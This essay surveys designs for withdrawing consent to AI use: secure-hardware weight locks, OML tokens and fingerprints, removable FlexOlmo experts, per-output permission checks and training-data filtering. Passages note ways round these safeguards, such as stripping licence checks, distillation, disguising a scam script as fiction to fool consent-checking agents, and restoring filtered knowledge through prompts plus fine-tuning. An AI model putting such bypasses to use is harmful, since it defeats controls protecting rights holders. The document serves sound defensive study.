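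Refusing the key may also take a while to have an effect. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the check typically happens once, when the program starts. A customer who never restarts the machine could go on using the model after the developer has withdrawn permission. The developer could prevent this with an expiring licence. For example, the program might have to renew the licence every 24 hours and erase the weights from memory if it gets no renewal. The program would need a clock that the customer can't turn back.

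The developer also has to decide what the program does when it can't reach the service. If it keeps running, the customer can avoid the withdrawal by unplugging a network cable. If it stops, a fault at the developer's end can shut it down for every customer. Reliable revocation requires the program to stop, which rules out long periods of offline use.

The loss of speed is small. In NVIDIA's test of a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, secure mode reduced output per GPU by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the workload. The larger drawback is that customers need particular chips and can modify the model only as far as the approved program allows. The stranger in the audiobook example could not have quantised the voice for his laptop or merged it with another one.

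*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, an attempt to standardise such locks. The standard ties weights to approved machines, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

### Downloadable models that need permission

Cheng, Contente and colleagues want to combine open distribution with an off-switch. In *OML* (2024), short for "Open-access, Monetizable, and Loyal", they propose a model that anyone can download and run locally, but that gives good answers only with the owner's permission. Permission covers a single input *x*:

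1. The user's computer turns *x* into a code, *h*(*x*), and sends the code to the owner.
2. If the owner approves, it uses a secret key *k* to make a token, *p* = σ(*h*(*x*), *k*), and sends it back. The token works only for that input.
3. The user gives the model both *x* and *p*.
4. With a valid token, the answer is almost the same as the original model's. With an invalid one, it is much worse.

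The owner would withdraw permission by no longer issuing tokens. Every copy would then stop giving useful answers, including copies the owner had lost track of. An ideal version of OML would therefore be a counterexample to the claim that nobody can end the use of copies outside their control.

The code can hide the text from the owner, which protects the user's privacy but prevents the owner from judging what the text is for. The actor could still end all use of her voice, but she couldn't allow novels and refuse political advertisements unless users revealed what they wanted it to read.

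It is much harder to build such a model than to describe one. The obvious approach is to add a check that runs the model only if the token is valid. Anyone with the files can find the check and remove it. Cheng and colleagues therefore want to entangle the check with the model's calculations so thoroughly that removing it would destroy the model. They consider several ways to do this:

- *Obfuscation* scrambles the program so that people have trouble finding the check. It costs almost nothing in speed, but a determined attacker can unscramble it.
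- *Secure hardware* runs the check and the model in a protected area. When they wrote, they thought that this ruled out large models because suitable GPUs were not on sale. NVIDIA's GPUs have since removed that obstacle.
- *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets the user compute on encrypted weights and get an encrypted answer, which only the owner can decrypt. It is often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. A reply that normally takes two seconds would take between half an hour and more than two days.

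Even if a model could never run without its owner's approval, someone could still train an imitation on its approved answers, which is called distillation. Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme is completely secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved requests, because the answers reveal enough to reconstruct what the model does. They also derive a limit on how many answers an owner can safely approve. The limit rises with the model's complexity and falls with the square of the error that an imitator will accept, so an imitator who accepts twice the error needs about a quarter as many answers.

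OML 1.0, the version they have built, omits the lock. Companies receive ordinary weights that the owner has trained to give secret replies to secret questions, known as fingerprints. The companies sign a licence, pay a deposit and report every use. Inspectors send the secret questions to public services. If a service gives the secret reply but has not reported the request, the company loses its deposit.

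If a company fails to report a share α of its requests, the chance of detecting this with *n* independent questions is 1 − (1 − α)^*n*. If it fails to report 5%, 100 questions give a 99.4% chance of detection. In tests on a model with about seven billion weights, the owner could add around 1,000 fingerprints with little loss of accuracy, and at least half typically survived ordinary fine-tuning.

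This is useful against businesses that serve the public, but Cheng concedes in slides for a talk on OML that inspectors will not catch private use. He also lists as a weakness that once a company has access, "it's impossible to revert the access". OML 1.0 can therefore be used to punish people who ignore a withdrawal, but not to disable their copies.

Another design locks only part of the model. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) publish weights that behave like an ordinary model until someone applies a secret key. The key rearranges about 5% of the weights, which gives the model extra abilities. They trained prototypes with 180 million and 650 million weights. The smaller one memorised 400 facts about invented people and could recall all of them with the key and none without it.

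The speech company could use this to publish a general model and sell access to the actor's voice, but it would be a poor way to keep her permission revocable. A customer with the key can save the rearranged weights as an ordinary file and never need the key again. Everyone who downloaded the public version would also have her voice in locked form, and could use it if one customer leaked the key.

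### Contributions that can be removed

Locks control who can use a whole model, but a contributor who withdraws usually wants to remove only her own part. Ordinary training makes that difficult because everyone's data changes the same weights. *FlexOlmo*, a language model by Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, keeps each contributor's part in separate weights.

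FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts. At each layer, it has several blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each piece of text. Normally a developer trains all the experts together. FlexOlmo's developers use a different procedure:

1. The developer trains a model on public data and gives it to every data owner.
2. Each owner adds one expert and trains it on private data, without changing the public model's weights.
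3. The owner returns the expert and a short list of numbers that tells the router what kind of text the expert is for. The data stay with the owner.
4. The developer puts all the experts into one model.

Nobody changes the shared weights, so what the model learned from an owner's data is in that owner's expert and its router entry. Deleting both removes the data's influence, so unlearning isn't needed.

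Shi and colleagues started from a public model with seven billion weights and added seven experts for subjects such as news, mathematics and code. The private datasets were simulated, so no real owner had to decide whether to take part. The average score over nine groups of tests and two writing tasks can be misleading because a few subjects improved far more than others:

| Test | Public model | FlexOlmo |
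|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Average over all tests | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41%, but the averages in its results rise by only 24%. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks.

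Keeping the data apart lowers performance somewhat. In a smaller experiment with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 using about twice as much computation. With equal computation, the jointly trained model scored 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo. Running several experts also takes more computation per reply. A version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much as an ordinary model with seven billion weights.

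Removal of an expert is not quite complete if the developer has tuned the router after combining the experts. This optional step improves the router by adjusting all its entries together, using public text that resembles the private data, so the remaining entries have adapted to an expert that may later be removed. Skipping the step lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for complete removal.

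An expert can also reveal some of its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents and got it to reproduce 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that had not been trained on them. *MetaMoE* (2026) adds that the router entry starts out as an average of the owner's private data, so an attacker can learn something about that data from it.

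### Removing one contributor

Suppose seven publishers each add an expert to the language model behind the talking guide, and one of them withdraws. If an operator hosts the model, the operator deletes that publisher's router entry and expert, which has about 4.3 billion weights and takes up nearly nine gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The guide can be running again within minutes, though it may answer questions about that publisher's books less well. The publisher has to trust the operator to delete any backups of the expert too.

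Removal is harder if the operator has since trained the shared weights on the guide's old replies. Some of those replies came from the withdrawn expert, so the shared weights have learned from it too. The operator would have to restore the earlier shared weights and repeat that training without the affected replies. It can do this only if it kept those weights and knows which experts contributed to each reply.

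Now suppose 1,000 people have downloaded the model. The operator can publish a new version with six experts, but it can't change the copies already downloaded. Complying is easier than usual, because people can remove the expert themselves and still have a working model, and that may well persuade more businesses to do it. Everyone else can keep all seven experts. Someone who wants the withdrawn material can even pick out the right expert, which would be much harder if the weights were mixed together.

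*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), describes a method called GRAM that looks similar. A developer trains one model with small removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Removing a module takes away most of the ability, which is then harder to restore through further training than it is after ordinary unlearning. The researchers tested models with 50 million to five billion weights, and the results stayed close to those of models never trained on the removed subject's data.

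GRAM is better suited to withholding dangerous abilities than to withdrawing consent. In the main experiments, text about virology always changed the virology module, but it also changed the shared weights about half the time. A developer can lower that fraction to separate the two more cleanly, but this makes the module less capable. FlexOlmo better suits someone who wants her influence removed, because its shared weights never learn from the private data.

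A developer can use a component much smaller than an expert for one person's data. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) keeps everything specific to a user in one file, so deleting the file removes that user's data from the system. The voice actor's adapter works the same way, provided nobody uses her recordings to train the shared model.

### Asking permission for each output

Even the owner of a removable expert can only leave it in or take it out. OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology, argues in *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) that data owners should be able to decide which answers their data support. It calls this attribution-based control.

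OpenMined traces the difficulty to two features of current AI. The "copy problem" is that owners lose control of their data once they hand it over. The "addition problem" is that training adds influences together, and nobody can recover the individual influences from the total. If you know only that a sum is 7, you can't tell whether it came from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5.

It proposes dividing a model's knowledge. Shared weights would hold common knowledge, such as grammar, and a privacy filter would keep out anything specific to one source. Each owner would keep the rest on their own server, which the model would query when needed. An owner could refuse particular requests, or withdraw completely by switching the server off. This would give owners more direct control than FlexOlmo because they would never hand over a copy. But users could still save the answers, and withdrawal would not remove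 what training had already put in the shared weights.

The evidence that this could work is mixed. RETRO, a model that looks things up in a database, matched GPT-3 with about 25 times fewer weights. But a privacy filter reduced the accuracy of a program that reads handwritten digits from 98.3% to 90%. OpenMined acknowledges that experiments still have to show that models can separate common knowledge from knowledge specific to one source, divide the latter by owner and recombine it efficiently.

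*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, by researchers at Sony AI, proposes a check that doesn't depend on dividing the model. Rights holders would record the conditions under which people may use their work, and AI agents would compare each request with those conditions, treating silence as refusal. The actor could allow novels, exclude politics and end all permission in 2028. To withdraw it sooner, she would change the record, and the next request would fail.

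Having agents check each request suits people who object to some uses but not others, because a single decision before training serves them badly. The check stops new output but doesn't delete or undo anything, and everyone has to trust the host to run it. The agents can also misjudge a request. For example, a fraudster could submit a script for a scam call as dialogue from a thriller. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the check.

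### Leaving the data out

A developer never has to remove data that it didn't use. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving a subject out of the training data also makes a model hard to retrain on it. They chose biology that could be relevant to weapons and built a two-stage filter. A program looked for listed terms, such as "pathogen", and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. A small language model then judged the rest.

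About 92% of the documents needed only the first stage, so filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which amounted to 8.42% of the main dataset. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but much worse on the biology questions. They remained resistant when researchers tried to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. Earlier safeguards can usually be defeated in a few hundred steps or fewer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering works even better if developers remove individual passages instead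 of whole documents, and that its effect grows with model size. It also warns that very capable models might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

An actor's refusal before training is more durable than a withdrawal afterwards. If people copy, quantise or merge a model that never learned from her recordings, those versions won't have learned from them either. Nobody has to find the copies or persuade their owners to do anything. The actor still has to trust the developer to leave her recordings out, but she doesn't have to trust the thousands of strangers who download the model.

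Leaving the actor's recordings out of the training data doesn't necessarily protect her voice. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered the biology questions well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. No defence they tested held up against such prompts combined with further training. A speech model that clones voices from short recordings has the same weakness, because a user can supply a recording of the actor and have the model imitate her even though she refused to let it train on her voice.

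To refuse early, people also have to foresee how their work might be used. Gayanne Potter could hardly have refused in 2021 a technology that, by her account, didn't yet exist in its current form. Developers can also miss pirated copies or unlabeled recordings. When they are unsure whether someone will agree, they could leave that person's work out of training and let a hosted model look it up in a database. They could then withdraw the work by deleting its entry. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for giving trusted users access to sensitive knowledge.

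### What is in use

Companies already sell several of these designs, but the ones that offer contributors the finest control are mostly research.

| Design | Stop | Delete | Undo | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Yes | If the provider is honest | No | In wide use |
| Gated release | If recipients comply | If recipients comply | No | In use |
| Encrypted weights in secure hardware | Yes, once the key expires | In effect, by destroying the key | No | On sale |
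| OML with a token for each input | Yes, in theory | No | No | No practical version for large models outside secure hardware |
| OML 1.0 | No, but it can penalise public use | No | No | Tested prototype |
| FlexOlmo | Yes, if hosted | Yes, if hosted | Yes, if hosted and the shared weights are clean | Research model |
| Attribution-based control | Yes | Owners keep their data | Except in shared weights | Proposal |
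| Consent for each output | Yes, if hosted | No | No | Proposal; Sora's characters were a simpler version |
| Leaving data out | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | In use |

NVIDIA's *Release Notes* announce the general availability of a system for running AI in secure hardware on machines the developer doesn't trust. NVIDIA also says its secure GPUs let businesses run Google's Gemini in their own data centres. The AI company Cohere uses the same kind of hardware to protect customers' data rather than model weights, as Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Cohere says neither it nor the cloud provider can see what customers send.

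Some developers of biological models filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. They did this for safety, not because anyone had refused consent.

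### Who controls the off-switch

Anyone who can end a permission remotely can do it for bad reasons. When Stability AI banned explicit images in 2025, people who had the weights on their own computers could ignore the new rule. If their copies had needed a new key each day, the company could have enforced the rule by withholding it. A developer could also switch off an old model to sell a new one, and a government could order the developer to cut off a newspaper. An attacker who took over the key-release service could cut off every hospital that used the model, or hand out the keys.

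Cheng, a supporter of locked models, begins his case for OML with complaints about hosted services, such as arbitrary account closures and answers that get worse without warning. He argues that owners need not have arbitrary power, because they could put the rules for granting permission in a smart contract, a program on a public ledger that anyone can inspect. This would make abuse easier to see, but customers could still lose access under an unfair rule that the owner had published in advance.

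*Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) proposes giving the power to the community that builds the model, not to a company. That protects users from one firm's change of strategy. It may do little for the voice actor, who would be one member among thousands and could be outvoted on her own voice.

Splitting the key is a more promising safeguard. Suppose five organisations each hold a part, and any three can renew the permission. An attacker would have to control three of them to issue a false renewal or block a genuine one. If each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three were would be about one in 100,000. But if the organisations shared the same software, one flaw could expose all five. The actor's union could hold one part, but she could still end the permission only if other organisations agreed.

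The harm also depends on how much the switch turns off. If the actor's voice is in a separate adapter with its own key, the company can withdraw that voice without disabling the general speech model or affecting businesses that use other voices. The licence could give the audiobook publisher a notice period in ordinary cases and allow an immediate shutdown if someone is using the voice for fraud.
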